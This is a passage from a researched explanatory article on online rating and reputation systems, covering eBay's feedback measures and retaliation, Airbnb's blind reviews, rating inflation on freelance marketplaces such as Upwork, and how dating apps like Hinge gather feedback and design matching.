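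The share who bought again was 0.30 percentage points higher with the new ranking, or about 3,800 more people among the 1.26 million. After adjusting for past purchases and for activity during the experiment, the difference shrank to 0.11 points, or about 1,300 people. Both differences are statistically significant. Nosko and Tadelis think that people in the treatment group may by chance have already been slightly keener shoppers, which would make the smaller figure the better estimate. However, that figure is adjusted for the number of searches during the experiment, which the new ranking could have changed, so it isn't fully reliable either.

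They also looked at just the 3.6 million users who bought something during those weeks, using the random assignment as an instrument, meaning that they counted only the variation in seller quality that the experiment had caused. Buying from a seller with an EPP ten points higher raised the chance that the buyer came back by about 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 4.4. Comparing the same purchases without the instrument gave 2.6. The close agreement suggests that buyers' own choice of sellers did not produce the cohort result, though the interval is wide.

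As in the cohort, the effect appeared among newcomers but not veterans. The return rate rose by 0.25 points among people with four or fewer past transactions, and by a statistically insignificant 0.03 points among those with 60 or more. Tadelis reports that Jaffe and colleagues later found a similar link between the quality of a stay and guests' return on Airbnb.

These gains are small, but the change that produced them was also small and did not reduce sales. A marketplace could plausibly gain more by giving EPP more weight, at least until relevance declined. The experiment doesn't show how much weight that would take.

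### What sellers would do if they knew

Nosko and Tadelis advise marketplaces not to publish EPP. One reason is that shoppers wouldn't know how to read it, since 88% sounds mediocre to people used to seeing 99%. The more serious reason is that sellers would probably harass silent buyers until they left a rating, which would bias EPP too.

For example, if Seller B pestered 30 of its 50 silent buyers into leaving a positive rating, its EPP would rise from 66% to 86% (129/150), and B would overtake A without improving its service. In the algebra above, B would have raised *a*, the posting rate, without changing *q*. Disappointed buyers who click "positive" to stop the emails would raise EPP still further.

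The 2011 experiment doesn't show whether a hidden EPP would stay reliable, because the change was unannounced and sellers had less than three weeks to notice it. Sellers watch their search position closely, so if the change were permanent, some would eventually notice that those with more ratings per sale ranked higher. Secrecy would probably delay manipulation and make it less precise, but EPP would still need regular checks against something sellers find harder to influence, such as disputes or whether buyers return. Nosko and Tadelis don't claim that EPP is the best possible measure, and they suggest that emails between buyers and sellers could add to it. An analyst could also try to correct statistically for which buyers leave ratings.

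### Retaliation on eBay

eBay's sellers had already found one way to discourage bad ratings. Until 2008 buyers and sellers could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately. A buyer who complained first gave the seller a chance to answer in kind. This mattered to buyers because many of them also sold things, and eBay combined their ratings from both roles into one score.

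*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007 in seven countries. Around 70% of traders left feedback. Both buyer and seller did so in 64% of transactions, compared with the 49% (70% of 70%) expected if they had decided independently. Much of this reciprocity was harmless or even useful. Sellers would promise a positive rating in return for one, which got many satisfactory sales onto the record.

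The timing of complaints suggests that sellers retaliated. When both sides left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a negative with a negative typically did so within a day, whereas those who gave a negative after receiving a positive took about three days. If both parties were simply annoyed by a bad sale, their ratings should agree about equally well whoever rated first, but the correlation was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. Among some 460,000 transactions that both sides rated, the seller alone complained in only 357, while both complained in 4,924.

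Sellers could also benefit from retaliating. eBay would remove ratings if both parties agreed, so a seller who had answered a negative rating with another could offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same. Bolton, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets*, warn that common withdrawal rules of this kind can backfire by encouraging strategic behaviour.

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels considered two remedies while advising eBay. One was blind feedback, in which neither side sees the other's rating until both have submitted one or the deadline has passed. The other kept the old system and added a detailed seller rating that only buyers could give and that the seller couldn't trace to a particular buyer. Blind feedback might have reduced the number of ratings, since sellers could no longer encourage buyers to leave a positive rating by giving one first.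 The detailed rating might have confused newcomers if unhappy buyers left a positive rating in public to avoid retaliation and gave their real opinion only in the detailed score.

Evidence from other sites favoured blind feedback, but not conclusively. When the programming marketplace RentACoder switched to blind feedback in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, though average ratings barely changed. On MercadoLivre in Brazil, where feedback was blind, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or withdrawn, compared with 1.4% on eBay in the United States. Brazil's postal and payment systems might explain some of that difference.

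So they built a small market in a laboratory, with 192 students trading over 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for a good worth between 100 and 300 units to them. The winner paid a price *p*, and the seller then chose what quality *q* to deliver, from 0 to 1. The seller earned *p* − 100*q*, and a winner who valued the good at *v* earned *qv* − *p*. Full quality was therefore always worth at least as much to the buyer as it cost the seller, but the seller had already been paid and gained only a reputation by delivering it. Buyers paid automatically, so sellers had no honest reason to complain about them.

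Under the old eBay rules, the students realised 47% of the value that perfect trading would have produced. The detailed seller rating increased this by 27%. Blind feedback increased it by 16%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Under either remedy, buyers rated middling quality, roughly 40% to 99%, more harshly than under the old rules. They rated very poor quality negatively under all the rules, so retaliation had mainly been suppressing milder complaints. Blind feedback also reduced the share of buyers leaving ratings from about 80% to 68%, whereas the detailed rating caused only a small, insignificant drop.

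eBay introduced detailed seller ratings in 2007. In May 2008 it went further and stopped sellers from leaving buyers anything but a positive rating. This was affordable by then, as Tadelis explains, because most payments went through PayPal and sellers no longer had to worry much about buyers who failed to send a cheque.

In a study Tadelis describes, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl followed about 15,000 eBay users from 2006 to 2009. After the 2008 change, buyers' detailed ratings of sellers rose significantly, and sellers did not leave the site any faster. Most likely, the existing sellers started to behave better. More honest reporting can't easily explain the rise. The detailed ratings were already anonymous, and buyers could leave them only along with ordinary feedback, so any unhappy buyers who now dared to leave feedback should have pulled the average down.

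But sellers had lost the power to retaliate with ratings three years before the October 2011 figures, so fear of such ratings cannot explain why so many unhappy buyers were still silent. Sellers could still send unpleasant messages, and Nosko and Tadelis count such harassment among the drawbacks of complaining. Buyers may also be lenient. In *Engineering cooperation*, a short survey of the research, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels suggest that people with a mildly bad experience may give a trader the benefit of the doubt when it isn't clear who was at fault.

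### Airbnb reveals both reviews at once

eBay's solution would not suit Airbnb, where a guest can wreck a flat as easily as a host can misdescribe it. Both sides need a way to warn others. Airbnb therefore tested blind feedback in May and June 2014, in an experiment that Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, analysed. In the control group, each review appeared as soon as its author submitted it. In the treatment group, Airbnb hid both reviews until the guest and the host had each written one, or until 14 days after checkout.

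The share of guests' reviews with five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. But one-star reviews from guests fell by 31%, according to Holtz and Fradkin (2020) in *Tit for Tat?*. Both changes would make sense if blind reviews make guests franker about ordinary faults and stop them from taking revenge on hosts who have criticised them. The number of reviews rose, whereas the fear about blind feedback on eBay had been that it would fall. People wanted to know what the other side had written, and the only way to see it early was to submit their own review. Mantica reports in *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* that the time between the two reviews fell by 35%.

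Fradkin and colleagues found no evidence that better ratings led to better matches. If the reviews had become more informative, worse hosts should have lost bookings, but the study found no such effect. Guests in the treatment group also did not travel more with Airbnb over the rest of the year, and the estimates were if anything slightly negative. The average rating had dropped by only 0.25%, which may have been too little for anyone to notice. Airbnb adopted the new system for the whole site that July anyway and was still using it seven years later.

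Fear of retaliation was also the smaller part of the problem at Airbnb. In a separate experiment, the company offered a $25 coupon to half of a group of guests who had gone many days without writing a review. The offer raised their review rate by 70% and cut the share of five-star reviews by eight percentage points. The experiments covered different guests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but many guests with lukewarm opinions had evidently not written reviews because nothing prompted them to. *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021) examined a version of this trial at listings with no reviews yet and found that the paid-for reviews were more negative but did not improve matches between guests and hosts.

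## Freelance marketplaces: ratings that rise faster than satisfaction

Missing ratings can't explain much of the problem with ratings on freelance marketplaces, where clients hire people for remote work such as programming, design and translation. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a large marketplace on which 82% of clients rated the freelancer when a job ended. Neither side could retaliate through its own rating, because the site revealed both at once. The average rating still rose from 3.74 stars out of five at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect five rose from 33% to 85%, over six years according to the paper's text but from 2007 to 2016 according to its chart. At first nearly 30% of jobs got three stars or fewer, and by the end almost none did.

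Ratings also rose on all four of the other marketplaces for which data over time were available: a rival freelance site, a home-sharing site, a site for short-term rentals of durable goods, and a services marketplace.

### Separating satisfaction from lower standards

A rise like this may reflect greater satisfaction, perhaps because the site improved its search or freelancers became better at working remotely. It could also be reputation inflation, in which clients give higher ratings without being any more satisfied. To distinguish the two, Filippas and colleagues used a second report of the same client's satisfaction with the same job, which clients had less reason to inflate. They estimated how this report corresponded to star ratings in an early period and used that relation to predict ratings in later years. They counted any amount by which actual ratings exceeded the prediction as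 inflation.

In April 2013 the site began asking clients for private feedback on whether they would hire the freelancer again for a similar project, and promised not to share their answers outside the company. Clients still left public star ratings for the same job.

| Would the client rehire? (private answer) | Share of clients | Gave about four stars or more in public | Gave close to five stars in public |
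|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 96% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 69% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 28.4% | 15.7% |

More than a quarter of the clients who privately said they would definitely not rehire a freelancer still gave that person at least four stars in public. These clients made up about 2% of all clients. Including those who would "probably not" rehire but also gave at least four stars raises the share to nearly 8%, or about half of everyone who gave a negative private answer. Hardly any clients publicly criticised a freelancer they had praised in private.

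In June 2014 the site replaced this question with a private score from 0 to 10. Over the following months the average private score fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly. Better service can't easily explain both trends. But the private scores cover less than a year, and the steepest rise in public ratings came in 2007, so Filippas and colleagues turned to the written reviews, which go back to the beginning.

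A model was trained on 1,492 reviews from the earliest quarter to predict a job's star rating from the words of its review, and was then applied to every later review. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars between early 2006 and early 2016, but the ratings predicted from the text reached only 4.25. By this estimate, lower standards account for 0.61 stars of the 0.90-star rise, or 67.7% using unrounded figures. The estimated share was 56.6% with a model trained on 10,555 reviews from a later period.

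Filippas and colleagues also made a simpler comparison, without a model. They found 7,300 sentences, such as "would hire again" and "terrible", that appeared word for word in reviews from both 2008 and 2015. The same sentence came with 0.11 more stars in 2015. The overall average had risen by 0.21 stars, so about 52% of the rise looks like inflation.

Filippas and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because written praise inflates too. One client, for example, called a job "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". But the figures could also be too high. Short reviews give limited information about how satisfied a client was, so the predictions of a model trained on them stay near the average of its training period. If clients had become more satisfied, the predictions would have reflected only part of the improvement, and the rest would have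 been counted as inflation. The matched sentences have a similar weakness, since "good job" covers a range of satisfaction, and clients who wrote it in 2015 may have been happier than those who wrote it earlier. The private scores don't depend on interpreting text, and they also indicate inflation. "Over half" is therefore a reasonable estimate, though not a guaranteed minimum. The journal version, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), attributes "much of" the increase to inflation.

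Rating inflation makes good and excellent freelancers harder to tell apart, because a five-star scale has a ceiling and both end up just below it. If every client could add a star, the ranking would stay the same and inflation would do little harm. Filippas and colleagues measured how much of the variation in ratings within each quarter depended on which freelancer had done the work. The unexplained share grew from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016, so clients could learn much less about a freelancer from a single rating.

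### Why clients stop giving bad ratings

Their explanation is that a bad rating costs the client something too. In their model, a job either succeeds, which is worth 1 to the client, or fails and is worth nothing. A share θ of freelancers are good and succeed with probability *q*<sub>H</sub>, while the rest succeed with the lower probability *q*<sub>L</sub>. Clients see only a freelancer's latest rating, good or bad, and pay what they expect the work to be worth. The argument then runs as follows:

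1. A bad rating harms the freelancer, whose pay for the next job is lower by an amount Δ*w*.
2. A fraction *c* of that loss comes back to the client who gave the rating, as guilt, complaints or a refusal to work together again. This fraction differs from client to client.
3. Telling the truth is worth *b* to the client. After a failed job, a client therefore gives a good rating anyway if *b* ≤ *c*Δ*w*.
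4. Other clients know that this happens, so they are less impressed by a good rating.

If *p* is the share of clients who report failures honestly and *k* is the chance that a randomly chosen freelancer's job fails, the penalty for a bad rating is

Δ*w* = θ(1 − θ)(*q*<sub>H</sub> − *q*<sub>L</sub>)² / (*k* − *pk*²).

Suppose half the freelancers are good and succeed on 90% of jobs, while the other half succeed on 50%. Then 30% of jobs fail. If every client rates honestly, 70% of ratings are good, and a bad rating leaves the freelancer 0.19 worse off on the next job. Now let *b* be 0.08 and let *c* be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across clients. Some clients start to hide failures, and the market settles when about half of all clients do. Then 85% of ratings are good, although the freelancers' work hasn't changed.

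This accounts for a rise that levels off, which is roughly the pattern in the data. Filippas and colleagues also argue that the process reinforces itself. Once most freelancers have fives, a four, which used to be a middling rating, makes someone look worse than almost everybody else. A client who used to give a four for decent work now gives a five, which makes the remaining fours look even worse.

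The equations don't cover this step, because they allow only two ratings. In the example, the penalty even falls from 0.19 to 0.16 as lying spreads and good ratings lose their value, which works slightly against escalation. The case for escalation therefore rests on a verbal argument, though there is some outside evidence that a rare bad rating hurts. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that an eBay seller's weekly sales growth dropped from 5% to −8% after the first negative rating.

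The theory also predicts that inflation should be weak where reviewers don't feel guilty about leaving a bad rating, as with films. Ratings of products do tend to be lower and more spread out than ratings of people, and they sometimes fall over time. Hotels are an intermediate case. Filippas and colleagues cite a study by Proserpio and Zervas in which guests left fewer bad reviews after hotels started replying to reviews, even though the hotels had not improved. A reply may remind reviewers that a person will read what they write.

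### What happened when private scores became public

In March 2015 the marketplace announced that it would use the private scores to calculate a new public score for each freelancer. To protect clients, it updated the public score only after five new ratings had come in, so a freelancer usually couldn't tell which client had given which rating. Private scores now mattered to freelancers but remained almost anonymous, which let Filippas and colleagues test their explanation.

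Private scores began to rise at once. The site had changed the rule for everybody, so there was no comparison group, and the rise could have reflected greater satisfaction if the new score helped clients choose better freelancers. Filippas and colleagues therefore used the written reviews again. The scores predicted from the text stayed roughly flat, while the actual scores rose relative to them by 0.13 points on average. In their preferred analysis, which compares each client with that client's earlier behaviour, the gap grew by 0.07 points immediately and then by 0.011 points a month.

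These are small amounts on a ten-point scale, but the average was already about 9.1. Filippas and colleagues calculate that at this rate it would reach the maximum in about seven years. Their own model predicts that the rise would slow down, so this straight-line projection is best read as an illustration, and the direction of the change matters more. Freelancers could not easily punish a client they couldn't identify, so Filippas and colleagues suspect that many clients didn't want to hurt someone's prospects. If so, anonymity can't solve the problem, because clients know that the rating has consequences whether or not their name is on it. The case is also an unusually clear example of Goodhart's law, since the private score was a useful check on the public one only while nothing depended on it.

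### Answers in words instead of stars

In *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, Garg and Johari (2019) tried changing what the answers mean. Their trial ran on the marketplace from the earlier study, which they identify as oDesk, now Upwork. For 90 days in summer 2018, the site added an optional question to the form clients fill in after a job. It randomly assigned each client to one version of the question or to a control group without it, and 66,755 clients submitted feedback.

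Each version had six answers. In the worded versions, two were negative, one was neutral and three were positive, so that a client could rate a freelancer positively and still reserve a higher answer for someone exceptional.

| Scale | Worst answer | Third answer | Best answer | Average (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4.59 |
| Compared with others hired | Worst Freelancer I've Hired | Average | Best Freelancer I've Hired | 3.76 |
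| Adjectives | Terrible | Good | Best possible freelancer! | 3.65 |
| Compared with expectations | Much worse than I expected | About what I expected | Beyond what I could have expected | 3.34 |

Clients chose a five in 80.6% of answers on the numerical scale, but chose the best answer in at most 35.8% on the scales that used adjectives. Both groups read the same question, so the labels alone accounted for the difference.

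Garg and Johari attribute this to people's dislike of feeling dishonest. Giving mediocre work a five doesn't feel like lying when a five has come to mean "acceptable", but it does feel like lying to call a mediocre designer the best you have ever hired. In the earlier model, the wording raises *b*, the value a client places on telling the truth. The trial also suggests that habit, which the model leaves out, keeps star ratings high, since clients still gave fives on the numerical scale even though none of these answers affected the freelancer.

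A wider spread of answers is useful only if it isn't random, so Garg and Johari checked whether the worded answers carried more information, starting with rehiring. Freelancers who got the best answer in the "compared with others" version were 1.56 times as likely as average to be rehired by that client during the trial. For those who got a five on the numerical scale, the figure was 1.18. Clients who gave less than a five almost never rehired the person. The numerical ratings could therefore separate unacceptable freelancers from the rest, while the worded ones could also identify the best. The test is limited because the same client gives the rating and decides whether to rehire, so a client who can't recognise bad code could be wrong both times.

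Garg and Johari also checked how well each scale agreed with the opinions of other clients. A freelancer might work for several clients during the trial, each of whom saw a different version of the question, so they used the freelancer's average from the other versions as a rough measure of quality. On the numerical scale, most freelancers scored highly whatever their quality, which made good ones hard to tell from middling ones. The "compared with others" scale separated them more clearly. The quality estimates are noisy because they came from as few as three ratings per freelancer.

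Operators need to know how many ratings it takes to put freelancers in the right order. Garg and Johari show that the ranking error shrinks roughly as e<sup>−*rk*</sup>, where *k* is the number of rounds of ratings and *r* depends on the scale. Every worded scale had a higher *r* than the numerical scale. In a simulated market of 500 freelancers, the numerical scale was much slower to reach the right order. Adjusting how many points each answer was worth helped a little, but the choice of words mattered far more.

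The improvement may not last. Average answers on the worded scales did not rise noticeably over the 90 days, whereas ratings on the site's new star scale rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 in its first three months in 2007. But among clients who rated often, answers on some of the worded scales rose by around 0.01 points with each job, which could add up to a full point after a hundred jobs. Garg and Johari hope that a steady supply of new clients would keep the average down.

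The greater doubt is whether clients would stay candid once their answers affected search results. Clients who read a note saying that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score answered almost exactly like those who had not seen it. Consequences may hardly matter with this kind of scale, or everyone may have already guessed that the question was a test. The events of 2015 make the second explanation more likely, and Garg and Johari acknowledge that some inflation is to be expected.

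Worded scales also have practical drawbacks. An operator has to write them separately for each language, and people in different cultures may understand the same phrase differently. Some operators may not want the extra detail. A ride-hailing company mostly needs to find bad drivers, and asking passengers whether a driver was above average could put drivers under needless pressure. Lyft instead describes four stars as "OK, could have been better".

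### Upwork's Job Success Score

Upwork no longer relies on the average number of stars to represent a freelancer. In an undated announcement, Upwork told users that it was removing the average from most of the site in favour of a Job Success Score, because that score had helped the best freelancers win more work. Stars for individual jobs stayed on their profiles. According to Upwork's *What is a Job Success Score*, its search algorithm places freelancers with high scores higher in the results. The score is therefore an input to a matching system as well as information for clients. In outline, Upwork gives the formula as

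score = (successful outcomes − negative outcomes) / total outcomes.

A failure counts twice in this formula, once as a lost success and once as a subtraction. A freelancer with nineteen successes and one failure, all weighted equally, scores 18/20, or 90%. Upwork describes 90% or more as excellent and warns that people below 79% may struggle to find work. A freelancer with nine successes and one failure scores 80%.

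Upwork calculates the score over the last 6, 12 and 24 months and displays the best of the three. This lets a freelancer recover quickly from a bad start. But someone whose work has recently got worse can also keep displaying their better 24-month score for some time.

Upwork tells freelancers that a job also counts as successful if the client is still paying more than 90 days after the first payment, even if that client never leaves feedback. Each 90-day period with a payment counts as an extra job, up to a weight of eight, and better-paid jobs count for more. If the extra jobs simply enter the formula as successes, a freelancer with one happy client of two years and one angry short-term client would score (8 − 1)/9, or 78%, instead of zero.

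Continued payment is harder to inflate than a star rating, because paying a freelancer out of kindness costs the client money. But it also depends on how long the work lasts and how hard the freelancer is to replace. A client may keep paying a mediocre programmer because nobody else understands the code, and stop paying an excellent logo designer after a week because the logo is finished. Upwork says that a lack of long-term clients doesn't count against anyone, but freelancers who have them can collect successes that the logo designer can't.

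Upwork has also changed how it treats jobs for which clients leave no feedback. Until November 2020, many of these jobs could lower a freelancer's score, according to Upwork's *No feedback contracts no longer impact Job Success Score (JSS)*. Since then, the calculation has ignored them, except in long-term relationships. This is fairer to freelancers whose clients are just busy, but it discards the kind of evidence that effective percent positive used on eBay.

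For years Upwork's Job Success Score combined public star ratings with clients' private answers about why the contract had ended and how likely they were, from 0 to 10, to recommend the freelancer. Upwork's *Job Success Score Update* (2023) announced that from 11 December 2023 public feedback would carry more weight, so that freelancers could more easily connect the score with what clients had told them. Freelancers would also get a score after two projects instead of four, if these were for at least two clients.

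Upwork has since stopped asking clients for private feedback, and only public feedback now affects a freelancer's score, according to Upwork's *How to view and share your feedback from clients*. Clients can still leave a private note, but the freelancer can read it and it doesn't affect the score. Upwork says it made the change because people found two ratings confusing. Freelancers also had some cause to complain, since a hidden answer could lower their score without telling them what to improve. But Upwork has dropped the more candid of its two measures. Even after the scores became public in 2015, Garg and Johari could cite evidence from oDesk that private feedback predicted a freelancer's future ratings better than public feedback did. Clients now rate freelancers from one to five stars, the scale on which inflation was worst.

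In its transparency report for 2025, Upwork (2026) acknowledged customers' complaints that scores, reviews and badges were hard to interpret and "didn't consistently reflect true performance or experience". It promised to rebuild the system during 2026 around measurable performance.

### Pressure on clients and bought ratings

Freelancers whose place in the search results depends on ratings have a strong reason to ask for good ones. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, points out that a dispute over a single review can affect whether someone gets work later. In a survey of clients on the marketplace that Filippas and colleagues studied, 20% had felt pressure to leave a more positive public rating. That figure doesn't separate polite requests from threats or show how many clients gave in, so we can't tell from it how much of the inflation came from this pressure.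 Filippas and colleagues also found signs of manipulation in forum posts, messages and complaints to the site, but they note that much of the bargaining probably happens by email, where nobody can count it. Revealing both ratings at once doesn't prevent bargaining, since the client and freelancer can agree on their ratings beforehand.

Upwork's rules suggest how people try to inflate ratings. Upwork removes feedback if it finds that someone bribed or threatened another user to get it, bought or sold it, or set up a fake contract to generate it. Its *Leave Feedback on a Contract* forbids clients to accept free or discounted work in return for a good review, and its *Give Feedback* bans "feedback building", in which users work together to raise each other's scores. These rules don't show how often any of this happens.

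Some permitted practices could also make public reviews more favourable than clients' opinions. If a freelancer refunds the full fee, the client's written review stays off the public profile, although the feedback still counts towards the Job Success Score. Clients can change a public review only if the freelancer unlocks it, and freelancers are presumably more willing to do so when they expect a better review.

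Garg and Johari point out that better-worded answers can't stop outright fraud, because a freelancer who controls a fake client's account will choose the top answer however it is worded. Giving more weight to expensive jobs makes fraud less attractive, since a perfect rating for a five-dollar job then counts for little. Upwork also uses language models to screen negative feedback for breaches of its rules and passes possible violations to a human reviewer, but this won't uncover paid-for praise.

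## Dating apps: asking both people how the date went

Clients on freelance marketplaces became reluctant to give bad ratings because they knew these could lose a freelancer work. A dating app can ask how a date went without publishing a score. Hinge has done this since October 2018 with a survey called "We Met", which starts when two people who have matched exchange phone numbers. Elite Daily's *Hinge's Newest Feature Is Designed To Make Your Next First Date Even Better* reports that Hinge had found such people met four days later on average, so the survey appeared four days after the exchange, when either of them opened the app. The first question is whether they went on a date. Anyone who says yes is then asked whether their date was the type of person they would like to see again, and can answer only yes or no.

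Hinge promises never to share the answers with current or future matches, and says it considers a "no" when recommending new people. Users therefore have some reason to be honest, since a false "yes" could lead the app to recommend more people of the wrong type. After a "no", the app also lets them report the person.

A dating app can't easily learn much from a "no" without a reason. Justin McLeod, then Hinge's chief executive, told Refinery29 (2018) that when people didn't like each other, the reason was generally chemistry and conversation. Both are hard to predict from a profile.

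### Who is missing from the 2018 figures

In early tests, 90% of users said their first date was great and 72% wanted a second, Engadget reported. If the same people gave both answers, at least 18% of them had a great date with someone they didn't want to go out with again. For an app that promises relationships, the 72% is the more useful number. But it leaves out several groups:

- people who got no matches, or whose matches never led to an exchange of numbers
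- people who exchanged numbers but never met
- people who chose the "don't ask me" option
- people who didn't open the app again, perhaps because the date had gone very well or very badly.

The 72% also counts individuals, but a second date needs both people to want one. If both people answered after every date, the share of dates after which both wanted another could be from 44% to 72%, and would be 52% if their answers were independent. Hinge asks both people, so it could publish that share.

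A spokesperson later told Bustle that 80% of users "report going on dates and wanting to see the person again", but didn't say whether this meant all users or only those who had been on a date. Bustle's *How Does The Hinge Algorithm Work* adds that there isn't really a way to measure how well the system pairs people.

Hinge still runs the We Met survey. Hinge's App Store description said in 2026 that the app asks how dates went to improve recommendations. But when Hinge explains the recommendation system it introduced in 2025, it lists users' preferences, dealbreakers, likes and matches, but not We Met. The system may give the survey answers little weight, or Hinge may have kept the explanation short. Hinge has not published evidence that We Met improves matches.

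### When both people have to want the match

A match on a dating app requires both people to want it, whereas an item on eBay can't turn down its buyer. *Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* calls this requirement a "coincidence of wants" and points out that a platform can't make two people match even if it knows what both prefer. Popular people also have a limited number of free evenings, so a recommendation that suits one user can reduce another's chances with the same person.

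This invented example has three men and three women. Each cell gives the chance that the man would want a second date, multiplied by the chance that the woman would.

| | Xenia | Yara | Zoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | 90% × 80% = 72% | 80% × 50% = 40% | 50% × 40% = 20% |
| Ben | 90% × 60% = 54% | 60% × 80% = 48% | 50% × 60% = 30% |
| Carl | 90% × 50% = 45% | 50% × 60% = 30% | 80% × 50% = 40% |

Every man likes Xenia best and has his best chance of mutual interest with her. An app that chooses a match for each man separately will send all three on dates with Xenia and none with Yara or Zoe. The expected number of dates after which both people want another is then 0.72 + 0.54 + 0.45 = 1.71. But Xenia can start a relationship with only one of the men, so the expected number of couples is 0.93, the chance that at least one of the three dates is one after which both want another. If the app instead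 pairs Ali with Xenia, Ben with Yara and Carl with Zoe, the expected number of couples rises to 1.60.

The worse arrangement would score higher in the survey. When all three men meet Xenia, 90% of the men's answers are positive, compared with 77% when each meets a different woman. Asking the women as well changes the figures to 77% and 73% across all six answers. The order stays the same because Yara and Zoe have no date to report on when all three men meet Xenia.

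The app also can't please everyone. If Ben and Ali swapped partners, Ben's chance of mutual interest would rise from 48% to 54%, but Ali's would fall from 72% to 40%.

*Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of congestion at CoupLink, a Japanese dating service. CoupLink estimated the chance that a man would log in and like a woman's profile, and the chance that she would log in and like him back. It then showed each man the women with the highest combined chance, so the same few women kept appearing.

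Sekiya and colleagues propose counting "effective dates". Their "date" is only a mutual like, which allows two people to exchange messages. They assume that a woman with several mutual likes in a day pursues one of them, chosen at random. If she expects μ mutual likes, each one counts as

(1 − e<sup>−μ</sup>)/μ

of an effective date. With three expected, each counts for about 0.32.

Their remedy works through all possible pairs, starting with the most promising, and stops recommending a woman once her expected mutual likes reach 1.5 a day. Few women are popular enough to reach that limit. In a simulation using CoupLink's own predictions, mutual likes fell by 21% compared with the existing system, while effective dates rose by 7%. The size of that gain depends on assuming that each woman pursues only one man a day, but some adjustment for congestion is clearly justified, because on the real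 service the most sought-after women received a large share of the likes and very few of those likes led to conversations.

### Success looks like losing a customer

On eBay, whether buyers returned was a useful check on their satisfaction, because a good purchase gave them a reason to shop there again. This check is less useful for a dating app, because someone who has found a partner has good reason to delete it. *Positive Customer Churn* (Dechant, Spann and Becker, 2019) uses the term "positive churn" for satisfied customers who leave because the service worked, which also happens in health care and weight-loss programmes.

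Suppose two apps each start the month with 100 single users. On the first, 20 find a partner and leave, and 50 of the other 80 come back the next month. On the second, 5 find a partner and leave, and 57 of the other 95 come back. The first app helps four times as many people find a partner and keeps a larger share of those still single (62.5% against 60%), but its overall retention is lower (50% against 57%).

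This gives a company that sells subscriptions a reason to keep people looking. McLeod has argued the opposite, telling Fortune (2024) that when Hinge gets people more dates, "we grow faster, and people tell their friends more." McLeod also denied that the algorithm steers people towards paid accounts. Match Group similarly promises to help people "connect and then step away" in *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4%* (2026), though the headline figure measures conversations inside the app.

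*Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (2025) offers some theoretical support for McLeod's position. In its model, a platform that collects fees only from unmatched users still has no incentive to keep them unmatched for longer. Users in the model know what kinds of people the platform will introduce them to, so the platform can charge for a good service. Real users can't see whom the app has decided not to show them, so the result is less reassuring for an actual dating app.

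### Matching people so that they come back

*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) makes retention the explicit goal. Its method, Matching for Retention (MRet), is based on a finding from a large Japanese dating platform that users with few matches were much more likely to leave the next month, and that the first few matches made the most difference. An app that maximises total matches gives many of them to popular users, who would probably have stayed anyway.

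MRet estimates a curve *f*(*x*, *m*), the chance that user *x* stays after receiving *m* matches. Suppose the app has one profile to show to *x*, and that *r* is the chance that *x* and a candidate *y* would match. MRet scores the candidate by how much the match would help to keep both people:

[*f*(*x*, *m*<sub>x</sub> + *r*) − *f*(*x*, *m*<sub>x</sub>)] + [*f*(*y*, *m*<sub>y</sub> + *r*) − *f*(*y*, *m*<sub>y</sub>)].

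A popular candidate adds little to the second bracket. Finding the best combination of profiles for a longer list would take too much computing, so MRet sorts candidates by an approximate score.

In a simulation with 1,000 users on each side, MRet kept more users than any of the practical alternatives, though it produced only about 70% as many matches as the system that maximised matches. That system kept hardly any more users than one that showed people at random.

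Kishimoto and colleagues also ran a simulation with records from the Japanese platform. They chose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with relatively many interactions and filled in the missing match data statistically. They estimated the retention curves from 60,000 separate records, grouping users by their characteristics and checking whether those who logged in during February 2025 did so again in March. MRet again came first. Maximising matches came second this time, ahead of a method that tried to give everyone a fair share of exposure, because matches were so rare that showing less promising profiles wasted most recommendations.

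MRet was not tested on live users, and the curves may exaggerate how much a match helps keep someone on the app. Keen users probably send more likes, get more matches and log in more often, so giving an indifferent user an extra match might not have the effect the curves predict. In the simulation it always does, because simulated users leave according to the curve.

Whether retention serves users depends on why they leave. Many people with no matches presumably leave disappointed, and giving them more of the available matches seems good for both them and the company. But MRet counts a user who finds a partner and never logs in again as a failure, and one who keeps searching as a success. It also gives little weight to finding someone another match once their retention curve has flattened, even if they are no closer to a relationship. Asking people why they are leaving would help distinguish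 those who found a partner from those who gave up, though some would delete the app without answering.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misleads

To find out whether a change works, companies usually run an A/B test, in which a random half of users get the change and the rest don't. This assumes that the change doesn't affect the people who don't get it. On a dating app it often does, because both groups are looking for the same partners.

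Suppose 200 men want dates and 100 women each go on one date a week, so each man has a 50% chance of a date that week. The app gives 100 randomly chosen men a profile feature that makes women twice as likely to choose them. Those men get about 67 of the 100 dates, and the other men get 33. The feature appears to double a man's chances, but it only moves dates from one group to the other. When the app gives it to all 200 men, there are still only 100 dates, and each man's chance is 50% again.

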